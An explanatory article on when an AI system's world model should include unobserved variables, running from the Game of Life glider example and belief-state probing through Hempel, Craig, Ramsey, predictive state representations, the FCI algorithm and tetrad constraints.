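# When an AI system should introduce unobserved variables into its world model

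## What is an unobserved variable in a world model?

An unobserved variable is a quantity that a model includes although no instrument records its value. Other names for it are "latent variable", "latent" and "hidden variable". A doctor uses one when attributing a fever and a cough to an infection, as does a sailor who infers a current from the boat's drift. An AI system that predicts its surroundings can model only what its sensors record, or it can also suppose that hidden quantities and objects explain those records. The question of when it should do so belongs partly to statistics and partly to the philosophy of science. It also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because a system's goals may refer to variables that it later replaces, and the people who oversee it may be unable to tell what its variables stand for.

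### A glider between two sensors

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches alignment theory, gives a small example set in the Game of Life. The game is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under simple rules. In the example, some scientists watch this world without knowing the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At each timestep, a sensor fires if its cell is alive.

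Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps (0.1% of 0.1%). The scientists find this pattern on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. Once A has fired, the chance that B fires 100 steps later is 10% instead of 0.1%. The scientists therefore suppose that an object, which they call a glider, travels from A to B.

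The scientists happen to be right. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further right and one cell further down, so it takes 100 steps to move 25 cells diagonally. But the scientists don't know about this pattern, because they have only two strings of bits and a guess about what lies between them.

The sensor readings are the observables here, the variables whose values the scientists record directly. Whether a glider is on its way is a latent. ARC's scientists also train a generative model, a probability model of how the observables (and any latents) come about together. Theirs turns a string of random bits into two strings of sensor readings. ARC imagines that it does this by filling a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and printing what happened at the two sensors. Every other cell in that grid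 is a latent too, yet no line of the program mentions a glider. The scientists and their model therefore describe the same readings in different ontologies, an ontology being the set of variables and kinds of thing in whose terms a model describes the world. One contains travelling objects and the other contains cells. (Locating the glider inside the trained model is the problem ARC built the example for.)

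A world model is the part of a system that represents its surroundings and predicts how they will change, including in response to actions. The idea dates back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) complain in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. Some use the term for video generators and others for the planning component of a robot. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

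An intervention is an action that sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Suppose the scientists could switch on the cell under sensor A by hand to test whether A's firing causes B's. If it does, B would fire after forced firings of A as often as after natural ones, about one time in ten. If a glider causes both, forcing the cell should have no effect on B, because a single live cell on empty ground dies at the next step without producing a glider. The scientists' records look the same in both cases, so a model can reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when the cell is forced.

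### Summing over the latent

A model with a latent variable predicts observables by summing over the latent's possible values. In a toy version of the glider hypothesis, the latent G equals 1 when a glider passes A and goes on to reach B, and 0 otherwise. Both sensors always fire when G is 1, and when G is 0 each fires independently on about 0.09% of timesteps because of other debris. To match the scientists' figures, G must equal 1 on about 0.0099% of timesteps.

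| Readings (A now, B 100 steps later) | With a glider | Without a glider | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0.0099% | 0.0001% | 0.0100% |
| Only A fires | 0 | 0.0900% | 0.0900% |
| Only B fires | 0 | 0.0900% | 0.0900% |
| Neither fires | 0 | 99.8100% | 99.8100% |

The last column is a distribution over observables alone. In symbols, with x for the readings and z for the latent,

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z),

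and for a latent that varies continuously an integral replaces the sum. Statisticians call this marginalising. Someone who received only the last column could predict the sensors exactly as well as someone who had the whole table, and would never have heard of gliders.

World models that include actions use the same sum. In Zhu's set-up, the environment has a state that the system does not observe, each action changes that state, and each state produces a reading. To predict the next reading, the system considers every state the environment might be in, weights each by its probability given the history so far, applies the action, and adds up the probability of each possible reading across those states.

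### A coin of unknown bias

Within the "without a glider" column, the two sensors are independent, and within the "with a glider" column, one sensor's reading adds no information about the other's. The correlation appears only when the two columns are added together. The sensors are therefore conditionally independent given whether there is a glider. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the value of the third is known, learning one of the two adds no information about the other.

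When a coin is flipped repeatedly, the flips are the observables and the coin's bias θ, its chance of landing heads, is the latent. If θ is known to be 0.7, the chance of two heads is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the first flip gives no information about the second. If θ is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the first flip is 1/2. The chance of two heads is the average of θ² over all possible biases, which is 1/3 rather than the 1/4 that independent flips would give. A first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the chance of a second to 2/3. In general, after k heads in n flips, the chance that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After seven heads in ten flips, it is 8/12, or about 67%.

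An unobserved variable, or latent, mediates between observables if they are independent once its value is known. *Natural Latents* (2025), a paper on latents that stay stable across different ontologies, gives the example of 1,000 rolls of a die, which are independent given the die's bias.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. With the bias unknown, a single flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Two flips together have 1.92 bits rather than 2, because knowing the first flip reduces uncertainty about the second by 0.08 bits. Somebody who knew the bias would have only 0.72 bits of uncertainty per flip, averaged over the possible biases. As flips accumulate, a good predictor's uncertainty about the next one falls, on average, from 1 bit towards 0.72. The average can't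 fall below 0.72 because past flips help predict the next one only by providing information about θ.

Researchers have tested language models, AI systems that predict the next piece of a text, on this coin. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that the models initially favoured heads but revised their predictions roughly as probability theory prescribes when the prompt contained a series of flips. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared models' predictions with the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule over 100 flips. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, though their predictions were often too close to 0 or 1.

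Accurate predictions of the coin's flips don't show whether a language model contains a variable for the coin's bias. The rule needs only the number of heads and the number of flips, so a short program could apply it without representing a coin at all.

### Variables that someone declares and variables that nobody does

In some world models, the unobserved variables are readable because a person or a program wrote them down. A causal graph has a labelled node for each variable and an arrow for each influence, and a simulation program has named fields for the hidden state. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs for simple games in which the player sees only part of the board. The language model received a task description, ten recorded episodes and a template of the hidden state,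 with fields such as the player's position, direction and carried object. From these it wrote code for how a game starts, what each action does and what the player then sees. The researchers scored each program by how closely its simulated observations matched the recorded ones, without using the true hidden states. This is a limited example of introducing unobserved variables, because the template had already named them and the language model mostly had to work out how they behave.

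Other models learn unobserved variables that nobody declared. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a neural network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to measure whether the reviewer was pleased, as accurately as the best sentiment predictors of the time. To count such cases without counting every variable, Li and colleagues require that a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the variable from the network's internal activity, and that no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input. The second condition excludes variables that the network merely passes along from the data.

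Hidden Markov models allow a stricter test. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each move. The best possible predictor of the symbols keeps track of how probable it is that the machine is in each state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on such symbols and found those probabilities in the networks' internal activity. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, then gave six already trained language models nothing but long strings of letters from 40 of these machines. A linear readout of the models' activity recovered the probabilities with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The models' predictions got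 much worse when the researchers overwrote that part of the activity with unrelated probabilities, but stayed about as good when they wrote in the right ones, which shows that the predictions depended on this variable.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language than strings of random letters. As a language model wrote, it was nudged towards one of eight unrelated features, and a hidden schedule determined which feature was active. A small transformer trained only on the resulting text learned to track the schedule. A linear readout identified the active feature 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the schedule and the language model, and 12.5% for blind guessing. Some of that accuracy did not come from training on the planted text, since a network trained only on normal text also beat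 chance.

Many current world models fall between these cases. Their engineers include a latent, a list of numbers that summarises the history, but training determines what the numbers encode. Zhu warns against confusing this list with the hidden state of the world. It may encode probabilities over several possible states, or whatever else helps with prediction and decisions, and need not match the world's state item by item. "Explicit" and "implicit" also have a second use. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit when the system can query it for simulated futures, which may be possible even if nobody knows what the model's numbers mean.

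### Four questions about one variable

Asking whether the scientists' system should add a glider to its world model could mean asking any of four questions, which can have different answers: whether the glider improves prediction, whether data can determine its properties, whether it corresponds to something real, or whether other people can understand it.

Treating the sensors as independent gets the rate of the pattern wrong by a factor of 100. Adding the glider corrects this error, but so does the plain record of frequencies in the last column of the table, which doesn't include a glider. Anyone who justifies the glider by its predictions therefore has to show what it adds to that record. One such addition would be answers about the forced cell.

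It is much less clear whether data can determine the glider's properties. Suppose gliders pass A twice as often as in the toy model, and half of them hit debris before reaching B. With a small adjustment to the rates of stray firing, this version gives exactly the same four totals. No number of readings from these two sensors could distinguish the two versions, though a third sensor halfway along the diagonal might. Statisticians would say that the number of gliders is not identifiable from A and B. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more generally. If everything a system has to predict depends on one coordinate of the world's state, the system can predict perfectly without distinguishing states that differ only in the other coordinates.

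In ARC's world the glider is real, or at least its five live cells are. A system's success is weak evidence that its latents match something real in this way. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if its latent state keeps all the information in the true state and changes in step with it under the same actions. They tested three leading designs on balancing and reaching tasks simple enough for the true state to be available, and none solved the tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. For one design, the reward it earned across 30 tasks did not correlate with the accuracy of its latent predictions. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the models psychologists use to explain test scores make consistent sense only if the latents exist, which counts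 against the view that latents are only bookkeeping and need not match anything.

Whether a person can understand an unobserved variable is a separate question. The scientists understand "something that travels from A to B" quite well without knowing what it consists of. Their simulator's cells follow the world's true rules, but a person looking through thousands of them would not easily pick out a glider. Variables are even harder to identify in neural networks. Balcells and colleagues could find the hidden-state probabilities because they had the specifications of the 40 machines and could calculate in advance what to look for. No one can do that calculation for a variable that a system has arrived at and no person has thought of.

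## Could a predictor do without unobserved variables?

The four totals in the glider table predict sensors A and B exactly as well as the glider does, without any reference to a glider. Philosophers of science have long asked whether every supposed entity could be replaced in this way. The best-known statement of the question is Carl Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958).

Hempel starts with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. But some kinds of wood sink, and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity (weight divided by volume) is lower than the liquid's. Hempel treats specific gravity as unobserved for the sake of the example. To apply the rule, a person weighs and measures the solid and the liquid, calculates the two unobserved quantities, and compares them to predict whether the solid will float, which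 anyone can check. But the rule works just as well with "weight divided by volume" in place of "specific gravity". The psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner had made the same objection to drives and other inner states. If a stimulus determines the inner state and the inner state determines the response, then the stimulus determines the response, and Hull saw no reason to "use several equations where one would do".

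Theoretical terms are words for entities, such as electrons, that scientists suppose exist but cannot directly observe. Hempel gave the name "theoretician's dilemma" to an argument that these terms are unnecessary. If they establish connections among observables, a law that states those connections directly could replace them. Otherwise, they serve no purpose. The argument does not need a sharp line between what people can and cannot observe because, as Lutz (2024) points out in *On Hempel on Hempel*, Hempel assumes only a basic vocabulary that people already understand. For an AI system, sensor readings can serve as this vocabulary.

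### Removing a term that has no definition

Specific gravity is easy to remove because it has a definition in observable terms. Most theoretical terms have none, but the logician William Craig and the philosopher Frank Ramsey found ways to remove those too. Both methods work on this small theory, adapted from one of Hempel's:

- Whatever glows on contact with air is white phosphorus.
- White phosphorus smells of garlic.
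- White phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30 °C.
- Whatever has an ignition temperature of 30 °C bursts into flame in air warmer than that.

Glowing, smelling of garlic and bursting into flame are observable. "White phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C" are the theoretical terms.

Craig's method begins with a program that works through every possible proof from the theory and keeps each conclusion that contains only observable terms. It will find "whatever glows smells of garlic" and "whatever glows bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C", along with endless rewordings and logical truths. The resulting list contains exactly the theory's observable consequences. It is not yet a usable set of axioms, because a person checking a proof must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom, and a sentence that has not appeared on the list so far might still appear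 later.

Craig solved this by repeating the nth sentence n times, joined by "and". If the sentence about flames comes second on the list, the second axiom is "whatever glows bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C, and whatever glows bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C". To check a candidate axiom, a person counts the repetitions, runs the program until it has produced that many sentences, and compares the last one with the repeated sentence. The repetitions add no content, because "P and P" is equivalent to P. *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?* (Matos, 2014) gives the full proof. The general result, Craig's theorem, is that if a program can list a theory's theorems, the theory has a set of axioms that a program can recognise. It holds for the observable part of a theory however one divides terms between the two vocabularies, provided a program can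 make that division.

Ramsey's method gives a single sentence. It replaces each theoretical term with a variable and puts "there exists" in front:

There are properties X and Y such that whatever glows has X, whatever has X smells of garlic and has Y, and whatever has Y bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C.

This Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the original theory. Any consequence that doesn't mention white phosphorus can't depend on which property X is, so it follows as long as some suitable property exists. The Ramsey sentence is also about the same length as the original. Hempel objected that it avoids hidden entities only in its wording, since it still asserts that properties of the supposed kind exist.

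Replacing a theory with its Ramsey sentence also makes reasoning more awkward. A chemist who discovers that white phosphorus dissolves in ether can't add "X dissolves in ether" as a separate sentence, because X has no meaning outside the original sentence. Ramsey compared such additions to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) notes that adding a theoretical claim to a theory and adding its negation instead may both produce true Ramsey sentences, so scientists' ordinary deductions can't be translated step by step in any simple way.

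Few philosophers have adopted Craig's version. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, collects the objections. The most damaging for a predictor is that the program that lists the observable axioms needs the theory they replace as its input. Hartry Field called the method "bizarre trickery" that does not explain anything in terms of a few basic principles. Ketland also reports Hilary Putnam's objection that observable vocabulary can describe unobservable things, such as "red" in "red blood cells". That objection has less force for a system whose basic vocabulary consists of time-stamped sensor readings.

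### Hempel's reply

Hempel accepted Craig's theorem but denied that it made theoretical terms unnecessary. The dilemma assumes that a theory's only purpose is to let people deduce some observations from others. Hempel answered that a theory should also support inductive inference, in which evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

Hempel's phosphorus theory lists five symptoms that all white phosphorus shows: it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. The theory gives no sufficient condition for being white phosphorus, so no observable symptom logically implies another, and Craig's method produces only logical truths. Yet a chemist who finds all five symptoms in one lump will infer that it is white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire in warm air. The chemist uses the theoretical term "white phosphorus" to get from the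 observations to this prediction, and Craig's axioms provide no way to do so without it.

Ramsey's version also becomes trivial in this case, if any class of objects counts as a property. A property that nothing has would satisfy the sentence. (The mathematician Max Newman had raised a broader objection of this kind in 1928, against a similar account by Bertrand Russell.)

Scheffler, Lehrer and Tuomela later defended versions of Hempel's claim, and Bohnert, Hooker, Stegmüller and Cornman opposed it. Much of the dispute was about how inductive steps combine. If P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R, but inductive support doesn't always carry over in this way. Learning that a pet has no fur raises the chance that it is a hairless cat but lowers the chance that it is a cat, even though every hairless cat is a cat. So it isn't enough for Hempel to show that the symptoms support "white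 phosphorus" and that "white phosphorus" implies the flame.

The chain holds if "support" means giving the conclusion a high probability. If the lump is 95% likely to be white phosphorus, it is at least 95% likely to catch fire. But this creates a different problem for Hempel, because the result is a probability of fire given five symptoms, and someone could write that number down without mentioning phosphorus. Craig's method discards everything that isn't a strict deduction, whereas summing over a latent variable keeps the probabilities. Hempel's example is therefore a good argument against Craig's axioms but a much weaker one against a predictor that stores probabilities of observables. Such a predictor still needs to get the 95% from somewhere, and a chemist who has the theory can estimate it for a kind of lump that nobody has heated.

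### The even process

A table of probabilities must list the possible histories, and for some simple systems no finite list is long enough. The standard example is the even process, a random string of 0s and 1s in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. A machine with two hidden states, A and B, generates it. In state A, the machine flips a fair coin. On heads it prints 0 and stays in A, and on tails it prints 1 and moves to B. In state B, it always prints 1 and returns to A.

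An observer who sees a 0 knows that the machine is now in state A and can track its state from then on. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. The average uncertainty is then 2/3 of a bit per symbol, the lowest any predictor can achieve.

Suppose a predictor uses only the last ten symbols. If they include a 0, it can predict as well as possible. If all ten are 1s, it can't determine whether the block began an even or an odd number of symbols ago. Its best estimate is a one-in-three chance of a 0, although the correct probability is either one in two or zero. A longer window makes this happen less often but can't prevent it, because blocks of 1s have no maximum length.

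| Symbols remembered | Chance that all are 1s | Uncertainty about the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.874 bits |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.792 bits |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.770 bits |
| 4 | 25.0% | 0.730 bits |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.675 bits |
| Entire past | 0 | 0.667 bits |

*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls the process infinite-order Markov, so no fixed number of past symbols is enough for the best prediction. But every two extra symbols halve the gap to the optimum. In *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, Travers and Crutchfield (2010) prove that for a broad class of such machines, an observer's average accuracy approaches its best level exponentially fast.

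The larger drawback of doing without unobserved variables is that the predictor needs more data. *Inferring Markov Chains* compares the even process with the golden mean process, whose machine has the same two states and transition probabilities but prints different symbols. The golden mean machine prints 1 when it stays in A, 0 when it moves to B and 1 when it returns. The last symbol therefore reveals the state, and a predictor needs to remember only that symbol. Both processes have 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty per symbol, but for the even process the researchers needed windows of at least ten symbols, and about 20 times as much data, to get close to that figure. Since the machines are otherwise identical, the difference comes entirely from how well the printed symbols reveal the state.

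Still, a predictor can handle the even process without supposing a hidden machine. It does need a memory that it updates with each symbol, but a single bit that records whether the number of 1s in the current block is odd or even is enough. We can define that bit in terms of past observations, so it is more like specific gravity than white phosphorus.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

A predictive state representation (PSR) turns this idea into a general method. It stores predictions about future observations instead of hidden states, and updates them as new observations arrive. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gave the first version to cover both random systems and systems that respond to actions. Each prediction is about a test, which is a sequence of actions and observations such as "press the button, see red, press again, see green". The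 prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A PSR stores the predictions for a small set of tests and can calculate the prediction for any other test from them.

For the even process, one number is enough. Let p be the predicted chance that the next symbol is 0, and start it at 1/3, the overall frequency of 0s. After a 0, set p to 1/2. After a 1, replace p with

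(1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p).

Until the first 0 arrives, p alternates between 1/4 and 1/3. After that, each 1 switches it between 1/2 and 0, and each 0 sets it to 1/2. These predictions are the best possible at every step, and the rule contains no hidden state.

Littman and colleagues use a slightly larger example with actions. Five positions lie in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The only informative observation is a 1, which appears when the system resets from a position already at that end. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it gradually falls towards 0.2. A window of fixed length fails here too, because a long run of floats can fill it. A PSR can model the system exactly with two predictions: the chance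 of a 1 if the system resets now, and the chance of a 1 if it floats once and then resets.

Updating those two predictions requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues prove their main result for linear PSRs, in which the prediction for any test is a weighted sum of the stored predictions. The result compares PSRs with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard models of systems with hidden states and actions. If the smallest POMDP for a system has n hidden states, a linear PSR needs at most n tests. This is because each test has a list of n numbers, its chance of success from each hidden state. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, so once a PSR has enough independent tests, every other test's list is a weighted sum of theirs. In the floating example, the linear version uses five tests for five states.

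Littman and colleagues suspected that a linear PSR could sometimes be much smaller than the corresponding POMDP. Two years later, *A Nonlinear Predictive State Representation* (Rudary and Singh, 2003) reported that linear PSRs had not achieved this compression, and introduced a nonlinear kind that can be exponentially smaller than the POMDP.

When there are as many independent tests as hidden states, the predictions for the tests carry the same information as the probabilities of the hidden states. In the even process, for example, the probability that the machine is in state A is always exactly 2p. In such cases, a linear readout of a neural network's activity that recovers either one can also recover the other. The experiments that recovered the probabilities of hidden states this way show that the networks track what matters for the future, but they therefore can't show whether a network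 represents a hidden machine or only its own predictions.

### What elimination costs

With enough memory and data, a predictor can do without unobserved variables without losing accuracy, and a PSR can do so without storing more numbers. Eliminating them might even make learning easier. Littman and colleagues note that programs which learn POMDPs often get stuck, because the hidden states start out interchangeable and nothing ties a particular state to the data. Predictions can be compared directly with what happens. But in 2001 easier learning was only a hope, since the paper left learning to future work and its proof builds the tests from a POMDP that is already known. The formula for p above was likewise derived from the two-state machine. These replacements, like Craig's axioms, are easiest to find for someone who already has the theory with the unobserved variables.

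Eliminating unobserved variables can make a description much longer. Stated only in terms of printed symbols, the rule of the even process is an endless list of banned strings: 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on. Any finite part of the list fails to ban some longer odd block of 1s. If each position also has a hidden label, A or B, two sentences are enough to state the rule. Hempel mentions a general result of Craig's, that the observable consequences of some theories have no finite set of axioms in observable terms. A predictor with a running memory doesn't need the longer description, so the problem affects only predictors that can do nothing but list observations.

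Longer descriptions usually take more data to learn. A predictor with a window of ten symbols must learn a separate probability for each of the 232 strings of that length that the even process can produce, whereas the two-state machine has one adjustable number, the bias of its coin. Similarly, in Hempel's phosphorus example, a full table of probabilities for the five symptoms and the flame has 63 independent entries. A model in which one hidden yes-or-no variable makes all six independent has 13: the chance that the variable is "yes", and the chance of each observable under "yes" and under "no". If the six observables are not in fact independent given the hidden variable, the smaller model will still learn quickly, but its probabilities will be wrong.

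Hempel's other reason for keeping theoretical terms was that they suggest new laws. Suppose the glider scientists install a third sensor on the same diagonal, 25 cells beyond B. Before it has produced any readings, someone who believes in gliders will expect it to fire 100 steps after B more often than chance. The totals for A and B contain nothing about a third sensor. Someone who wanted to avoid mentioning gliders could say instead that firings along this diagonal tend to repeat four steps later for each cell of distance. That rule would apply to the third sensor just as well, and the glider adds nothing to this prediction once someone has the rule. But the rule is hard to think of, and the idea of a moving object gives people a reason to relate distance to delay.

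The same difference appears when the scientists can act. The tests in a PSR include actions, so the scientists could add one in which they force the cell under A and watch B 100 steps later. They would need many trials to learn its probability, which the glider hypothesis gives in advance. If they later acquire a tool that clears the cells between the sensors, the hypothesis also implies that using it about 50 steps after A fires will usually keep B from firing. A predictor without gliders makes no prediction about the tool until someone has used it. It therefore has no such prediction to revise if gliders turn out not to exist, whereas scientists who believed in them would be wrong about the third sensor, the forced cell and the tool all at once.

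## Which patterns in data point to a hidden variable?

Some patterns in data make it less risky to assume a hidden variable exists. A predictor can record these patterns without one, but they rule out causal explanations that use only observed variables.

The best-known rule for inferring a hidden variable from data is the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave in *The Direction of Time* (1956). It holds that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. If an earlier event causes both, the two are independent once we know whether that event occurred.

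Reichenbach's example is a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% after bad food and 10% otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

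But the correlation doesn't show that the food made them ill. Suppose the leading man catches illnesses from the leading lady, so that he is ill on 42.9% of the nights when she is ill and on 11.7% of the nights when she is well. Every combination of sick and healthy actors then has the same frequency as before. The data fit equally well if she catches illnesses from him, and observing more nights couldn't tell us which of the three explanations is right.

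Some correlations need no causal explanation. Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other. Successive years are not independent samples, so two unrelated trends will look correlated. A system that reads sensors over time will find many such pairs.

A third observable can help. If X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known, Y may be their common cause, as Reichenbach expected, but it may also be a step on the way from X to Z or from Z to X. If X and Z are independent but become correlated once Y is known, the only graph over the three variables that fits is one where X and Z both cause Y, which statisticians call a collider. Two adjacent colliders are enough to show that there is a hidden cause.

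### Two heated rooms

Two rooms each have a heater that switches on at random on half of all days and warms its own room by one degree. The sun also shines on half of all days and warms each room by one degree, but nobody records it. Let A and B be the two heaters, and X and Y the temperature rises in their rooms. In the records, X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, but A is independent of Y and B is independent of X.

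Someone who has only these four columns can work through every way of explaining the correlation between X and Y:

- If X affected Y, then A, which affects X, would also affect Y. But A and Y are independent.
- If Y affected X, then B would also affect X. But B and X are independent.
- If A or B were a common cause of X and Y, then A would be correlated with Y, or B with X. Neither is.

No causal graph over the four variables is left, so some unrecorded variable must affect both temperatures.

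This argument assumes that effects don't cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness. Suppose the sun reaches only room one, warm air carries every degree of room one's rise into room two, and heater A also drives a fan that cools room two by exactly one degree. Then Y = X − A + B, which gives the same records as the shared sunshine. Exact cancellations are rare, but near-cancellations also cause trouble, because a finite sample may not distinguish a weak dependence from none. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) notes that the range of models with near-cancellations can be substantial.

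The argument also assumes that the records are not a biased selection of days. For example, room one might get only morning sun and room two only afternoon sun, with morning and afternoon sun independent of each other. A solar-powered logger saves a day's readings only if the sun shone at least once. On the saved days, a cloudy morning guarantees a sunny afternoon, so X and Y are negatively correlated, while A is still independent of Y and B of X. The pattern appears even though the two temperatures have no common cause, but there are still hidden variables. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) proves that under selection this pattern implies a chain of hidden causes. The chain may run through the selection rule, as it does here with the morning and afternoon sun.

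### The FCI algorithm

Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that Peter Spirtes proposed, extends this reasoning to any number of variables. *Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) lists its steps. FCI starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables, and records that set. In the example, this removes the links A–Y, B–X and A–B and leaves the chain A–X–Y–B.

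FCI next looks for colliders. A and Y are both linked to X but not to each other, and they are independent when X is unknown, so FCI draws arrowheads into X from both. As expected with a collider, A and Y become dependent once X is known. On days when X is 1, either the heater or the sun warmed the room but not both, so if the heater was on, the sun wasn't shining and Y can't be 2. The same reasoning puts arrowheads into Y from X and B, so the link between X and Y has an arrowhead at each end, X ↔ Y. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that, if there is no selection, this means a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and neither affects the other.

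Further rules settle as many of the remaining link ends as possible. The ends at A and B stay open here because independence tests alone can't show whether a heater affects its room or merely shares a hidden cause with it. FCI also draws at most one link between two variables. If X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both, the output shows only an arrow from X to Y, without marking the hidden cause.

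With real samples, FCI finds few hidden causes. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) hid some of the variables in datasets with known causal graphs and checked which pairs of variables each method marked as sharing a hidden cause. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of marked pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs found, and equals 1 for a perfect answer. When they hid a random 15% of the variables in 14 benchmark datasets, FCI scored 0.064 and their own neural network, trained on synthetic causal systems, scored 0.087. FCI scored 0.202 when they hid variables with several effects. FCI can't mark pairs in which one variable also affects the other, but leaving those pairs out raised its scores only to 0.075 and 0.228.

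### Four measurements of one thing

FCI relies on independences in the data, but a hidden variable that affects every measured variable may leave none. Suppose people's scores on four exams depend only on a single ability and independent luck on each exam. The correlation between a score and the ability is called the score's loading, and the four loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their loadings, for example 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for exams 1 and 2. Even after adjusting for the other two exams, those scores have a correlation of 0.51. No pair of scores is independent, with or without such adjustment, so FCI keeps every link and finds no colliders.

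Four exams can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of the two within-pair correlations. If one ability is behind all four exams, the three products are equal because each contains every exam's loading once. The right-hand column below shows what happens if exams 1 and 2 depend on one ability and exams 3 and 4 on another, with a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities.

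| Product of correlations | One ability | Two abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exams 1 and 2 × exams 3 and 4 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
| Exams 1 and 3 × exams 2 and 4 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.315 × 0.24 = 0.0756 |
| Exams 1 and 4 × exams 2 and 3 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.0756 |

These equalities are called tetrad constraints. They are good evidence against the two-and-two split, but several other structures satisfy all three. In *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012) point out that the equalities also hold when one latent is behind three of the observables and another is behind the fourth, however the two latents are related. If exam 4 had a loading of 0.75 on a separate ability that had a correlation of 0.8 with the first, its effective loading on the first ability would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and every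 correlation in the middle column would stay the same.

All three products would also be equal if there were no hidden variable and the score on exam 1 directly affected the other three scores. Exams 2 and 3 would then be independent once the score on exam 1 was known. In the example, they still have a correlation of 0.20 given that score, which rules this structure out. A structure in which one of the scores affects the ability instead of depending on it is harder to exclude. According to *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010), a set of observables that passes the test may include one whose arrow from the latent is not a genuine, unconfounded effect.

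Inferring a hidden variable here also requires assuming faithfulness. A graph without latents can reproduce any set of correlations if it has arrows between all four exams and suitably chosen strengths, but the equal products would then be a coincidence.

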